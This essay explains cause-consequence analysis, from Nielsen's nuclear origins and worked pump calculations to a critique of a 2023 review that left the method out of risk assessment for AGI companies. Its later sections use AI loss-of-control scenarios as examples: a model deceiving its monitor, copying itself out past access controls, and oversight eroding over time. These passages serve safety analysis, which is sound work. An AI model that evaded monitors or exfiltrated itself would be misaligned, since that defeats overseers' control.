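# Cause-Consequence Analysis and Its Use for AI Risk Pathways

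## What cause-consequence analysis is and where it came from

Cause-consequence analysis (CCA) is a risk assessment method for tracing both the causes and the possible outcomes of one chosen event in a single diagram. Nielsen (1971) proposed it in *The Cause/Consequence Diagram Method as a Basis for Quantitative Accident Analysis* at Risø, the research establishment of the Danish Atomic Energy Commission, as a way to study accidents in nuclear installations. It is now one of more than forty techniques in *Risk management* (2019), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). However, a 2023 review of techniques for companies developing advanced AI did not include it.

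### Fault trees, event trees and the critical event

CCA joins two kinds of diagram, and a battery lamp can illustrate both. *Phased Mission Analysis Using the Cause-Consequence Diagram Method* (Vyzaite, 2007) uses a lamp with a push button, a battery, a fuse and a bulb. Suppose a household keeps such a lamp for power cuts.

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event, called the top event, to its causes. For example, if the top event is "no current flows through the lamp", the battery may be flat, the fuse may have blown or the bulb may be broken. Any one of these is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate. If the lamp had two batteries, each strong enough alone, the battery supply would fail only if both were flat, so the analyst would join those two causes with an AND gate.

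An event tree works forwards from a starting event and branches on whether each safeguard succeeds. Here, the starting event is someone pressing the button. The circuit either closes or does not, and if it closes, current either flows or does not. This gives three paths but two outcomes, because the light stays off in two of them. The tree shows what can happen next, but not why the current might fail.

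The household picks up the lamp because the house lights have gone out, which neither diagram yet includes. A fallen power line, a fault at the substation or a blown main fuse can cause the outage, and the household turns to the same lamp whichever of these is the cause. Nielsen calls an event like this, with many possible causes and several possible outcomes, the critical event.

A cause-consequence diagram has the critical event at its centre, in this case the loss of the house lights. The analyst draws a fault tree for that event on one side and a consequence diagram on the other. The consequence diagram consists of condition boxes, delays and outcomes. A condition box is a yes/no branching point such as "does current flow through the lamp?". Its "no" branch can have a fault tree that includes the flat battery, the blown fuse and the broken bulb. A delay marks the time that passes between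 two events. If the battery lasts three hours, the power company must finish its repair within that time to keep the household out of the dark.

Putting everything on one sheet can also help an analyst notice a common-cause failure (Nielsen writes "common mode failure"), in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. For example, if the household stores both of its lamps in the cellar, a single flood can ruin them, and the same flood may have blown the main fuse.

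### Why Nielsen started in the middle

Fault trees date from the 1960s and remain the most common way to predict system failures in safety-critical industries, according to Andrews and Tolo's *Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2)*. Nielsen therefore already had a tool for finding causes, but he wanted to help safety assessors put probabilities on reactor accidents. For that, they needed the logical connections between a "spectrum" of causes and a "spectrum" of consequences. He suggested measuring the consequences by the quantity of fission products (the radioactive remains of split atoms) that reached the population.

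A fault tree alone could not supply those connections, because building one begins with a precise definition of the unwanted event. Damage to the reactor fuel comes in many degrees, and Nielsen thought it impossible to define its character and extent in advance. An analyst could instead start from a single fault, such as a valve that closes by accident or a failed temperature regulator, and work forwards to find everything that could follow. Nielsen judged this overwhelmingly difficult when the choice of fault was arbitrary.

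Nielsen observed that in a graph connecting all the relevant causes to all the relevant consequences, the paths from several independent causes may meet at a "common node", an event beyond which the paths are identical. An analyst who starts at that event can search back to its causes and forward to its consequences, and draws the shared part only once. Nielsen required that such a critical event could result from many independent causes and that it call on the same protective systems whichever cause produced it. If one cause called for an emergency shutdown and another for extra cooling water, they would not share a critical event, because they would need different consequence diagrams.

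He suggested that the critical event in a reactor might often be a vital parameter crossing its safety limit, and he wanted analysts to look for such events under three headings: reactivity accidents (in which the chain reaction runs out of control), loss of coolant, and loss of coolant flow. Vyzaite reports a later and broader version from Nielsen, in which the critical event is an unintended function of a component that controls the main balance of energy or mass. One example is a stop in the flow of feed water.

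The first choice of critical event is provisional. While tracing causes, an analyst may discover that several supposedly independent systems on the diagram share one electricity supply. Loss of that supply then becomes another critical event, with its own diagram. Nielsen was especially concerned with these common mode failures and listed four sources of them: a change in the characteristics of the protected system, an unrecognised dependence on a common element, human error, and the disabling of a safeguard by the accident it is meant to stop. He thought the worst category occurred under accident conditions, when the circumstances that create the need for protection can also disable it.

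Nielsen described the method as a combination of existing graphical tools. The symbols for the cause side came from a series of articles on industrial risk by K. L. Browning, and those for the consequence side, slightly modified, came from a 1968 article on reactor accidents by O. Knecht and H. Keil. Among the consequence symbols, he singled out the one for a delay, because the time between events can decide which course an accident takes. He added the connection between the two sides. The "no" exit of a condition box stands for a well-defined failure, such as "the emergency pump does not start", which is what a fault tree needs as its top event. A fault tree had been unusable for fuel damage as a whole because it lacked such precise definitions, and the consequence diagram supplies them.

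In practice, Nielsen allowed each safeguard only two states, correct functioning and its worst failure, which produced a "discrete spectrum" of consequences. Real safeguards can work partly or late, and he acknowledged that a full account would give continuous ranges of damage. He defined safeguards broadly, avoiding the usual term "engineered safety system" because it excluded ordinary control equipment that might, for instance, bring a reactor to a safe state by reducing its power a little.

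The method spread first through work at Risø. In *A Cause-Consequence Chart of a Redundant Protection System*, Nielsen, Platz and Runge applied it to the core spray system of a nuclear plant and accounted for how often operators test the components. Taylor, also at Risø, began to automate the drawing of the diagrams, which was then skilled manual work, in *A semiautomatic method for qualitative failure mode analysis* (1974). Taylor described the diagram as a combination of fault trees and flow charts and recommended it for computer control and operating procedures, where the order of steps matters. The method spread more slowly outside the nuclear industry. In *The Propagation of Faults in Process Plants*, Andow, Lees and Murphy reviewed methods for the chemical and related industries. They found that cause-consequence analysis was not yet in wide use but expected that to change.

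### The entry in IEC 31010:2019

The IEC standard, IEC 31010:2019, replaced a 2009 edition. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) adopts the 2019 text unchanged as a national standard. The entry on CCA recommends the method over a single fault tree when, for example, sequences of events may be easier to work out than causal relationships, the fault tree might become very large, or separate teams may be responsible for different parts of the analysis.

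For a spacecraft mission, for example, an analyst could put the event everybody wants to avoid, "loss of crew or vehicle", at the top of one enormous fault tree. IEC's alternative is to pick intermediate events, such as ignition failure or thrust failure, and give each its own fault tree. These events then feed into event trees that trace what happens to the mission. The intermediate events lie where the technical side of the system meets its operation, and a propulsion team could plausibly analyze the causes of a failed ignition while mission planners analyze its effects.

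IEC distinguishes two variants of CCA. When the analyst needs detailed causes and can accept a general description of the consequences, the analysis uses a small event tree with large fault trees (CCA-SELF). When the consequences need more detail, it uses a large event tree with small fault trees (CCA-LESF). *Formal FT-based Cause-Consequence Reliability Analysis using Theorem Proving* (Abdelghany and Tahar, 2021), which applies CCA to an electrical power network, reports that industrial safety assessments mostly use the first form. That form suits a well-understood plant, where engineers know the few ways an incident can unfold and mainly want to know how likely each component is to fail.

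The strengths listed in the entry include being able to analyse failures that follow one another in time, account for delays, and represent causes and consequences together. An analyst who has the necessary figures can also estimate the probability of each consequence, using a calculation that Nielsen demonstrated on a pair of pumps.

According to IEC, however, CCA is more complex than either a fault tree or an event tree, both in drawing the diagram and in handling dependencies between its parts when calculating results. Analysts therefore tend to reserve it for cases where the possible consequences are serious enough to justify intensive effort. Valaityte and Dunnett, in *An algorithm for automated cause-consequence diagram construction*, say that building the diagrams by hand is very time-consuming, expensive and a source of human error. They were proposing an algorithm as the remedy,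 but Taylor had already described much the same difficulty at Risø in 1974.

### How it differs from event trees and bow ties

An event tree with fault trees attached is very close to CCA. In IEC's entry on event trees, analysts may take the probability that a control fails from a separate fault tree, and Vyzaite regards CCA's condition box as identical to the yes/no branch of an event tree. But a cause-consequence diagram can also include the causes of the starting event, which is simply given in an event tree. Paths in a consequence diagram can also rejoin at a single box, while the branches of an event tree only divide.

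The more important difference is how the methods treat time, though the sources describe it differently. Fault trees relate events at one moment, so Andow and colleagues were right that CCA differs from conventional fault trees by taking account of the order of events. They made the same claim about event trees, which is too strong, since IEC counts the treatment of timing as a strength of event trees. But event trees cannot easily represent duration, such as a safeguard that works late or a recovery that comes after an hour. CCA has a delay symbol for these cases.

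Where neither order nor delay matters, the choice between the diagrams is a matter of convenience. Andrews and Ridley (2001), in *Application of the cause-consequence diagram method to static systems*, applied CCA to such a system and got the same result as with the equivalent fault tree. They still preferred CCA for its efficiency, because it gave an exact probability without converting the diagram into another form that would lose the record of how the failure comes about.

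A bow tie is a simpler diagram, with causes on the left of a central event, consequences on the right, and safeguards drawn as bars across the lines between them. It may well descend from CCA. Pilkington reports in *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* that bow ties are believed to have evolved from the cause-consequence diagrams of the 1970s and to have first been called "butterfly diagrams", although nobody has established their exact origin. The earliest generally accepted mention is in 1979 course notes from the chemical company ICI.

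The bow tie has no logic gates. According to IEC, it cannot depict causes that lead to the event only in combination, which a fault tree would show with an AND gate. The household's two lamps would be two bars on the same line. An analyst could write "flood" beside each as something that might defeat it, but the drawing has no gate to show that one flood defeats both. *Lessons Learned from Real World Application of the Bow-tie Method* (Lewis and Smith, 2010), written by consultants who warmly advocate the method, still advises against using it to model complex relationships between controls or to calculate an absolute level of risk. Lewis and Smith value it because people at every level of an organisation can read it and because it connects each control to the tasks and people that keep the control in working order.

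An annex to the IEC standard contains indicative ratings for each technique, and the contrast between CCA and the bow tie is plain there:

| Technique | Starting data needed | Expertise | Type | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-consequence analysis | medium to high | moderate to high | quantitative | medium to high |
| Fault tree | high for quantitative analysis | depends on complexity | qualitative or quantitative | medium to high |
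| Event tree | low to medium | moderate | qualitative or quantitative | medium |
| Bow tie | low | low to moderate | qualitative or semi-quantitative | low |

IEC's scale defines low expertise as intuition or a day or two of training, and high expertise as significant training or specialist knowledge. The annex also lists CCA for tactical and operational decisions, while the bow tie can be used for decisions at any level, including strategic ones.

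The label "quantitative" in the first row needs some caution. IEC accepts that analysts can use both fault trees and event trees without numbers, and it is hard to see why a method that combines the two should require them. According to the CCA entry, the method gives probabilities only "if quantified". Nielsen was interested in probability, but he suggested that the method was perhaps first of all a tool for defining and presenting problems. A design engineer could use it to explain a system to the statistician, who would do the calculations later. A shortage of data is a weaker objection to that use. IEC similarly accepts that the rigour that quantitative techniques require can improve the understanding of a risk even when the data are insufficient and the result remains uncertain.

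## How a cause-consequence diagram is built and calculated

An analyst draws the whole diagram before adding any numbers. IEC 31010 lists the steps in its 2009 edition but not in its 2019 edition. Nielsen demonstrated the calculation on a system of two pumps, which is small enough to follow through every step. Pump 1 runs continuously and pump 2 stands by. If the flow from pump 1 stops, an operator should notice this on either of two pressure instruments and switch to pump 2 by hand. The valves have separate power sources, but both pump motors share one electricity supply.

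### Drawing the diagram

The analyst first chooses the critical event, which here is that the flow from pump 1 stops. Many faults can cause this, and they all call for the same response. Nielsen advised splitting a critical event into sub-cases, each with its own diagram, when its causes would lead to clearly different consequences or when a single diagram could not have well-defined delays. For example, a flow that dwindles over an hour gives the operator far longer to act than one that stops at once.

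The analyst next builds the fault tree for the critical event, usually stopping at the level of pumps, valves and measuring channels rather than going down to individual bolts. To help analysts find causes, Nielsen sorted failures into primary, secondary and input failures. A primary failure happens under normal conditions, as when a bearing in pump 1 wears out. In a secondary failure, a problem elsewhere damages the component, as when a burst pipe soaks the motor. In an input failure, the component receives a false signal or loses its supply, as when a working pump stops for lack of electricity. Nielsen placed common-cause failures among the secondary and input failures, so the analyst knows to look for them there.

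Before using the tree for calculation, the analyst has to check that the events below each gate are both necessary and sufficient for the event above it. "The operator is tired" cannot be the only event under "the operator does not start pump 2", because tired operators usually do start the pump. According to IEC, a tree that fails this check may still be useful for displaying causes but is not valid for calculating probabilities.

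The analyst then orders the conditions that follow the critical event, normally by when they arise. For the pumps, these are "does pump 2 start?" and "does pump 2 keep running?". Each question becomes a condition box, and each "no" exit gets its own fault tree. Pump 2 may fail to start because the operator makes a mistake, its valve stays shut or its motor has a hidden fault. The operator may also have no warning because both pressure instruments are broken, a combination that needs an AND gate. Finally, the analyst writes an outcome at the end of each path. Pump 2 takes over on one path, and all flow is lost on the other two.

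A delay belongs in the diagram wherever timing can change the outcome. Hollo and Taylor (1976), in *Algorithms and programs for consequence diagram and fault tree construction*, give an example with a heater and a pile of dry waste paper. When the heat reaches the paper, the paper begins to smoke and sets off an alarm. It starts burning after 5 units of time and is completely burnt 20 units later. The fire brigade starts work either 10 or 30 units after the alarm and needs 3 more to put the fire out. It saves some of the paper if it starts after 10 units, but after 30 the paper has already gone. The brigade responds in both cases, so a yes/no box without a delay would give both the same outcome.

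A full diagram often contains boxes that make no difference because both exits lead to the same continuation, and Vyzaite removes them. Abdelghany and Tahar illustrate this with a motor that should stop after a set time. Relay contacts, a timer or a fuse can each stop it. A complete diagram with these three boxes has eight paths, but once the relay contacts have opened, the state of the timer and the fuse no longer matters. Removing the unnecessary boxes leaves four paths.

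### Multiplying and adding

The analyst finds the probability of a path by multiplying the probabilities of the exits along it. If several paths reach the same outcome, the analyst adds their probabilities. Suppose the relay, the timer and the fuse each fail to stop the motor one time in ten. The motor keeps running with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and it stops with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.999. The two results add up to 1 because exactly one of the paths must occur.

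The probability at each box is conditional on everything that has already happened on the path. IEC's example is a sprinkler system after an explosion. The analyst needs the chance that the sprinklers work in a fire caused by an explosion, which may be much lower than their success rate in routine tests.

Simple multiplication also requires the failures to be independent. In IEC's sample event tree, an explosion happens about once in 100 years and starts a fire in 80% of cases. The sprinklers fail one time in 100 and the alarm one time in 1,000. An uncontrolled fire with no alarm therefore has a frequency of 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 8 in 100 million per year. If, in one fire in 100, the explosion also cut a cable that both the sprinklers and the alarm depend on, this alone would give a frequency of 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.01, or 8 in 100,000 per year, a thousand times higher. IEC warns that overlooking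 shared components can make estimates too optimistic, and its procedure for CCA requires analysts to deal with such dependencies before calculating.

### Taking out a shared cause

To account for the pumps' shared electricity supply, Nielsen took the loss of power out of the diagram and showed it separately. His calculation used probability distributions over time, but this example uses single invented probabilities for one year to make the effect easier to see. Suppose pump 1 stops through a fault of its own with probability 0.10 and the shared power fails with probability 0.01. Pump 2 fails to start with probability 0.05 and, if it starts, stops later with probability 0.02.

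If the power fails, both pumps are out of action and all flow is lost. If the power holds, all flow is lost only when pump 1 stops and pump 2 then either fails to start or starts and later stops. The probability of total loss is:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.0168

This is about 1 in 60. An analyst who overlooked the shared supply would put a separate loss of power in each pump's fault tree. Pump 1 would then stop with probability 1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.109, and pump 2 would fail with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0783. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.0085, about half the correct figure.

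The mistake also distorts decisions about what to improve. The table shows the probability of total loss after halving either the risk of a power failure or the risk that pump 2 fails to start.

| | Shared power extracted | Power treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.0168 | 0.0085 |
| Half the risk of power failure | 0.0119 | 0.0077 |
| Half the risk that pump 2 fails to start | 0.0144 | 0.0059 |

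The correct calculation shows that a more reliable power supply is the better investment. The mistaken calculation makes work on pump 2 look better because it treats pump 2 as usually able to take over during a power failure, when the failure would stop pump 2 too.

Andrews and Ridley turned extraction into a general rule, which Vyzaite describes. The analyst adds a new condition box, such as "is the power on?", before the first box that depends on the shared cause, and copies the rest of the diagram onto both exits. The analyst then sets the loss of power to true in every fault tree that contains it on the "no" copy, and to false on the "yes" copy. For the pumps, the "no" copy shrinks to a single outcome, total loss, and the "yes" copy gives the rest of the sum above. However, each extracted cause can double the diagram before any reduction, so three shared causes could mean eight copies.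 The rule also works only for shared causes that somebody has already noticed.

### Probabilities that change over time

Yearly figures ignore when a failure happens. If pump 1 stops in November, pump 2 has to last only until the end of December, but if pump 1 stops in January, pump 2 must run for most of the year. Nielsen therefore used distribution functions, which give the probability that a failure has happened by any time t. He started with the probability that the plant has needed pump 2:

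Pd(t) = Pp1(t) × (1 − Pe(t))

Here Pp1(t) is the distribution for pump 1 stopping while the power is intact, and Pe(t) is the distribution for loss of the common supply. Nielsen combined the result with the distributions for pump 2's failures to find the probability of at least one total stop during a chosen operating time.

According to Nielsen, Pump 2 fails to start because of faults that stay hidden until somebody tests the pump or needs it, so the chance of failure depends on how long ago it was last tested. If such a fault has a 1% chance of arising each month, a pump that passed a test yesterday will almost certainly start, but one that last passed a test ten months ago has nearly a 10% chance of failing.

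Testing was therefore an important part of the 1975 core spray study. Nielsen and colleagues used the diagram to calculate two measures of the probability that the system would malfunction, and indicated that analysts could vary the parameters of the calculation to choose a test policy. For example, a plant could compare monthly and quarterly tests on the same diagram by changing one input.

Nielsen drew a second version of the pump diagram that allows for repairs. It includes a delay for the mean repair time of pump 1, followed by a condition box for whether the repair has succeeded. Under the plant's procedure, the operator returns to pump 1 only if pump 2 stops. With the invented figures above, even if pump 1 were ready to take over again in nine cases out of ten, the probability of total loss would fall only from 0.0168 to 0.0151, because a repaired pump 1 doesn't help when the power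 fails or pump 2 never starts.

### Dependence without a shared cause

Some failures affect each other even though there is no common cause to extract. Vyzaite gives the example of a relay that must close to start a motor and open later in the sequence. If the relay stuck closed during an earlier run and nobody noticed, the motor will start normally but the later step will fail. An analyst who treated the two steps as independent would miss this connection, and would even allow the relay to be both stuck open and stuck closed on the same path.

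*Reliability of sequential systems using the cause–consequence diagram method* (Andrews and Ridley, 2001) introduced a symbol for such cases, which separates a condition that already exists from an event that occurs at that moment. The analyst places the question "Is the relay already stuck closed?" before the first step. If it is, the relay cannot fail to close and is certain to fail to open. If not, the relay can still stick closed between the two steps, so the analyst calculates the probability of that from the time between them.

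The University of Nottingham's *Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory for Fault Tree Analysis* explains that when two pumps share a load and one fails, the other has to work harder and becomes more likely to fail. A cause-consequence diagram can represent this by giving the other pump a higher conditional probability of failure after the first one fails. The calculation becomes harder when pumps repeatedly fail, return from repair and share the load again.

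Markov methods suit such systems because they list the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. But Ridley (2000), in *Dependency modelling using fault-tree and cause-consequence analysis*, points out that a Markov diagram grows rapidly with the number of components and does not readily show why the system fails. Ridley therefore combined Markov methods with fault trees. D2T2, the more recent framework from Nottingham, takes a similar approach. It keeps the fault tree to show how a failure comes about and uses Markov and other methods for the calculation (NxGen Project, *NxGen newsletter 2*, 2024).

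### Drawing and checking by computer

Taylor's semiautomatic method begins with a block diagram of the plant. Each block represents a piece of equipment, with equations for how it behaves when it works and when it fails. The procedure takes an event at the input of one block, uses techniques from automated theorem proving to deduce the event at its output, and carries the result to the next block. It also traces backwards to check that the other inputs make the event possible, and deletes any event that contradicts conditions earlier in the chain.

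These rules let Taylor define a "complete" analysis, though only relative to the failures that the equations described. Such an analysis took a lot of computer time and produced a diagram so detailed that somebody had to edit it before it was useful. Taylor preferred to leave an engineer in control, partly because the engineer would be more likely to notice flaws in the plant model. In 1974 Taylor still applied the rules by hand to draw the main example, a system for delivering measured amounts of gas.

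Two years later, Hollo and Taylor had programs that constructed both consequence diagrams and fault trees on a computer with 8k words of memory. They recommended automated construction as a quick first pass before a more detailed analysis, because it could not account for human errors or environmental effects. That omission is serious in a search for common-cause failures, which can begin with an operator's mistake or a flood.

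Progress after that was slow. In *Development of an algorithm for automated cause-consequence diagram construction*, Valaityte, Dunnett and Andrews (2007) still thought nobody had published a satisfactory method for automating the diagrams' construction. Their algorithm uses a map of how the components connect and a decision table for each component. A pump's table, for example, would show that fluid flows if the pump has power and is in working order, and does not flow otherwise.

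Abdelghany and Tahar checked the mathematics with HOL4, a program that accepts a theorem only if it follows from a few axioms by fixed rules of inference. They proved formulas for multiplying the probabilities along a path with any number of condition boxes and for adding the probabilities of paths that reach the same outcome. Their proofs fill about 16,000 lines. The proofs assume that component failures are mutually independent, so an analyst still has to find and remove shared causes before using the formulas.

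Abdelghany and Tahar tested the formulas on a standard model of a power network with ten generators, and calculated that the average customer would be without electricity for 6.37 hours a year. Two other reliability tools gave the same figure. Five Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate the answer by repeated random trials, gave results between 5.80 and 7.05 hours. Abdelghany and Tahar present this spread as a weakness of simulation. But two of the five runs gave a solar plant a probability of outage above 1, which is impossible, so the spread may be partly due to errors in this particular simulation.

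The verified 0.99 probability that each solar plant is unavailable is also strange, because the formula behind it calculates the chance that at least one part fails during the year. A plant that breaks down once and returns to service the next day would count as a failure, although it was available for the other 364 days. HOL4 could not have caught this error, because the algebra is correct and the mistake is in interpreting the result as unavailability.

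## Why a 2023 review of techniques for AGI companies left it out

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) examines which risk assessment techniques from other industries could help companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can at least match people across a broad range of mental work. The review focuses on catastrophic risks, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global political order.

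Koessler and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, started from the list in IEC 31010:2019 and added popular techniques from finance, aviation, the nuclear industry and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 techniques and selected ten: scenario analysis, the fishbone method, risk typologies, causal mapping, the Delphi technique, cross-impact analysis, the bow tie, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), checklists and risk matrices.

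The review narrowed 100 techniques to ten. It excluded those that cover only business risks, neglect unlikely but extreme events, or aim to make people perform routine tasks reliably. It also excluded many techniques developed to assess hardware, on the assumption that hardware failures matter much less for catastrophic risks from AI. Among the rest, it favoured techniques that can examine complex interactions, combine the views of different people and clarify future developments. It also favoured qualitative techniques over quantitative ones, and included only one where several were very similar.

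### One row in an appendix

Koessler and Schuett list CCA only in an appendix table of techniques they did not select. They describe it as "a combination of ETA and FTA" (event tree analysis and fault tree analysis) and give "Same reasoning as for ETA and FTA" as the reason for excluding it. They do not discuss delays, the critical event or anything else the combination adds.

The 2023 review gives almost identical reasons for excluding event trees and fault trees. It classes both as traditional hardware reliability techniques and suggests they may be too simplistic for catastrophic risks from AI, which involve complex interactions between events that are not simply yes or no. According to the review, both also overlap with techniques it selected, since a bow tie has a fault tree on its left side and an event tree on its right.

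The fullest version of this argument is a reply to Barrett and Baum (2017). Their paper, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, had proposed both kinds of tree for studying an AI far more intelligent than humans. In their fault tree, a catastrophe requires four things together: such an AI is physically possible, somebody builds it, it gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and its actions are unsafe. Humans might build it directly, or build a "seed" AI that designs ever more intelligent successors, so an OR gate joins these two routes. Its actions are unsafe only if its goals are unsafe and nothing deters it, so an AND gate joins these two conditions.

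Koessler and Schuett reply that the two trees reduce risks to binary events and linear causal chains, and may be too simple on their own to provide deep insights. But they add that variations of the trees "may be very useful". CCA is arguably such a variation, so it is odd that they repeat the objections to the plain trees in its row.

The argument for leaving CCA out has four premises: CCA is a technique for hardware, it treats events as binary, it cannot show complex interactions, and the bow tie method already covers what it covers.

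### People and software as causes

Koessler and Schuett accept that most hardware techniques can be applied to other problems, but they doubt that these techniques suit AI, because AI systems and their risks are so complex. CCA's origin in hardware is therefore a weak reason by itself for leaving it out, and depends mostly on the claim about complexity.

CCA also covered more than hardware from the beginning. Nielsen wanted the cause side to reveal "software" causes too, meaning things like human failures. On the consequence side, he treated an operator's intervention like any other safeguard. IEC also allows hardware failures, software failures and human errors in a fault tree, but warns that the nature and extent of human errors can be hard to define.

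Taylor (1982), in *Fault tree and cause consequence analysis for control software validation*, showed how to extend such an analysis through a computer program. The analyst starts with an unwanted event in the plant and traces it back to the computer's output. A small fault tree for each program statement then shows what must have been true before that statement ran for the output to occur. The analyst works back through the program to its inputs, then back into the plant.

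Suppose a program turns on a water heater whenever the temperature reading is below 60 degrees, and the unwanted event is the heater running in an empty tank. The program switched it on because the reading was low, and the reading was low because the sensor was hanging in cool air after somebody drained the tank. The sensor, the program and the heater all worked as designed, but the tree still shows the path to the accident.

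Taylor saw an advantage in judging the program by its effect on the plant, since specification errors caused about half of the failures in operating software. But the trees became very large, because each IF statement adds a branch. A loop could make a tree grow indefinitely unless the analyst limited the number of rounds or proved by induction that no round could produce a dangerous output. Taylor doubted that anyone could validate a whole practical program this way and recommended dividing programs into modules.

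This work answers the objection that the method is only for hardware, but it does not let an analyst look inside a modern AI model. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, not from program statements that an analyst can trace one at a time. An analyst would therefore have to treat "the model attempts a forbidden action" as a basic event and study the people, software and safeguards around it.

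### Events that are not yes or no

Nielsen conceded that giving each safeguard only two states was a simplification, and IEC lists the same limitation for fault trees and event trees. This is no problem for a monitor that catches six in ten forbidden actions, because it either flags a particular action or does not, and the analyst can give the "no" exit a probability of 0.4. A model's skill at deceiving its monitor is harder to represent because it comes in degrees and may keep growing, so the analyst would have to choose a more or less arbitrary threshold.

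Some safeguards work, but too late. CCA has a delay symbol to represent this, so the reasoning for event trees does not fully apply to CCA in these cases.

Branching points can also have more than two exits. One of the event trees in Barrett and Baum shows when a breakthrough might make superintelligence possible, with a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100. Koessler and Schuett also excluded the master logic diagram, which they describe as similar to a fault tree but not limited to binary events, and gave the same reasoning as for fault trees. Evidently, allowing more than yes/no events was not enough to get a technique onto their list.

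### Interactions and feedback

The objection about complex interactions is more serious, but it covers several kinds of interaction, some of which CCA can show. A cause-consequence diagram can include causes that act only in combination, failures that make later failures more likely, and, through extraction, a single cause behind several failures, so it is unfair to call it one linear chain.

Feedback is much harder to represent, because a cause-consequence diagram runs from causes to outcomes with no arrow leading back. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI company that uses its own AI agent to write code. Once reviewers accept the agent's code, the agent reads it as context for its next task. Over months, the company's tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's judgement, so any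 systematic bias in the agent also enters the tests that should catch it. An analyst could draw several rounds of this cycle, much as Taylor did with program loops, but would have to decide beforehand how many rounds to include and what changes in each.

Sometimes there is no obvious critical event either. Carlucci and colleagues describe a company in which staff grant more and more exceptions to the agent's restrictions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, and control doesn't fail on any particular day. An analyst could enter "safety policies are out of date" as a shared cause of several failures. This would show why the safeguards fail together, but not how the policies became outdated.

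For this reason among others, Carlucci and colleagues set aside fault trees, event trees and bow ties, which they say assume a clearly identifiable triggering event. They cite Koessler and Schuett in support, although the 2023 review recommends bow ties. AI Safety Book's *Component failure accident models*, a textbook's question-and-answer page, similarly argues that feedback loops make it hard to trace an accident to a root cause. This is the best reason for leaving CCA out, but it applies much more to some risks than to others. For example, a model that copies itself to an outside computer does so at a particular moment, and an analyst can put that event at the centre of a diagram.

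### The case for STPA

Koessler and Schuett suggest that causal mapping and STPA are better suited to complex interactions. In causal mapping, a group draws arrows between events, and the arrows can form loops. One map in the review shows how ineffective regulation may reduce support for new regulation.

STPA instead begins with who controls what. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the system's controllers, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive. For each action, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, take it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Finally, the analyst looks for causes. In an aircraft example that Koessler and Schuett take from the STPA handbook, wheel speed signals may briefly drop to zero during anti-skid braking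 and mislead both brake controllers about the aircraft's state.

The argument for STPA is that accidents like this are typical. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis, most accidents in complex systems with a lot of software begin with unsafe interactions between components that are each working "as designed". Koessler and Schuett found the argument convincing enough to include STPA even though the IEC list does not.

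In their STPA analysis, Carlucci and colleagues found that a safety team might shut down an AI agent only after it had produced harmful outputs, because the approval procedure was slow or the warning was stuck in a queue. They present such findings as a strength of STPA over other methods. CCA could represent this case with a delay between the warning and the shutdown, but STPA is better at finding it, because the analyst has to ask about bad timing for every control action, while a CCA analyst has to notice without being prompted that the delay matters.

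STPA mainly produces lists of unsafe control actions and their causes, while a cause-consequence diagram shows which combinations and sequences of events lead to which outcomes. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because estimating severity and likelihood would require operational data that AI companies do not publish. They also acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw different control structures from the same sources.

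Koessler and Schuett were cautious about STPA too. Its inventors claim that it finds more causes of accidents than other techniques, but Koessler and Schuett described its advantage over established techniques as contested, because it may find different causes rather than additional ones. They therefore recommended using it to complement other techniques. They also complained that there was no standardised way to use it, but SAE International, an engineering standards body, published an STPA standard in March 2025.

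### Overlap with the bow tie

Guidance on the website of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes bow ties as combining fault trees, event trees and cause-consequence diagrams with earlier ideas about safety barriers. Bow ties therefore overlap with cause-consequence analysis, and a review that includes only one technique from each family has to leave out the others.

However, Koessler and Schuett find the same weakness in the bow tie. They write that it assumes a linear causal chain and ignores interactions between causes, consequences and controls, which makes it unsuitable for risks such as competition between AI companies. This criticism applies more to the bow tie than to CCA, since the bow tie has no logic gates.

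One of their own examples shows what a bow tie can miss. They suggest a bow tie for an AI model that copies itself during or shortly after training, and they list access controls both among the measures that prevent the copying and among those that limit the damage afterwards. But if the model used a weakness in the access controls to make the copy, the same weakness may let it get past them again. A bow tie shows the controls as two bars on opposite sides of the event. In CCA, the analyst would extract the weakness as a shared cause and see that the second bar may add little protection.

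Koessler and Schuett prefer the bow tie because it is simple and quick, and because it focuses on controls and the work that keeps them effective, such as training and audits. These are good reasons for a company to start with a bow tie, but they do not show that CCA would add nothing.

### Effort and the lack of data

The effort CCA requires does not seem a good reason for leaving it out, and Koessler and Schuett do not mention effort in the row. The prospect of several million deaths would surely justify it, and some of the selected techniques also take a lot of effort. The review describes STPA as time-consuming to learn and apply. Cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how each event would change the likelihood of the others, can take several months. Koessler and Schuett rate both techniques "encouraged", the weakest of their three levels of recommendation, and advise companies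 to begin with bow ties and use STPA for complex issues. They could have given CCA a similar role.

Their preference for qualitative techniques is a stronger argument, at least against calculating probabilities. Barrett and Baum expected to have no empirical data for large parts of their trees and proposed using expert judgement instead, despite its poor record in predicting AI progress. The problem remains in 2026. According to Carlucci and colleagues, there is no established way to divide a loss of control over AI into measurable steps, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate, and no reliable test of how likely a model is to misbehave. Multiplying guesses along a path would produce a number that looks precise but has little evidence to support it.

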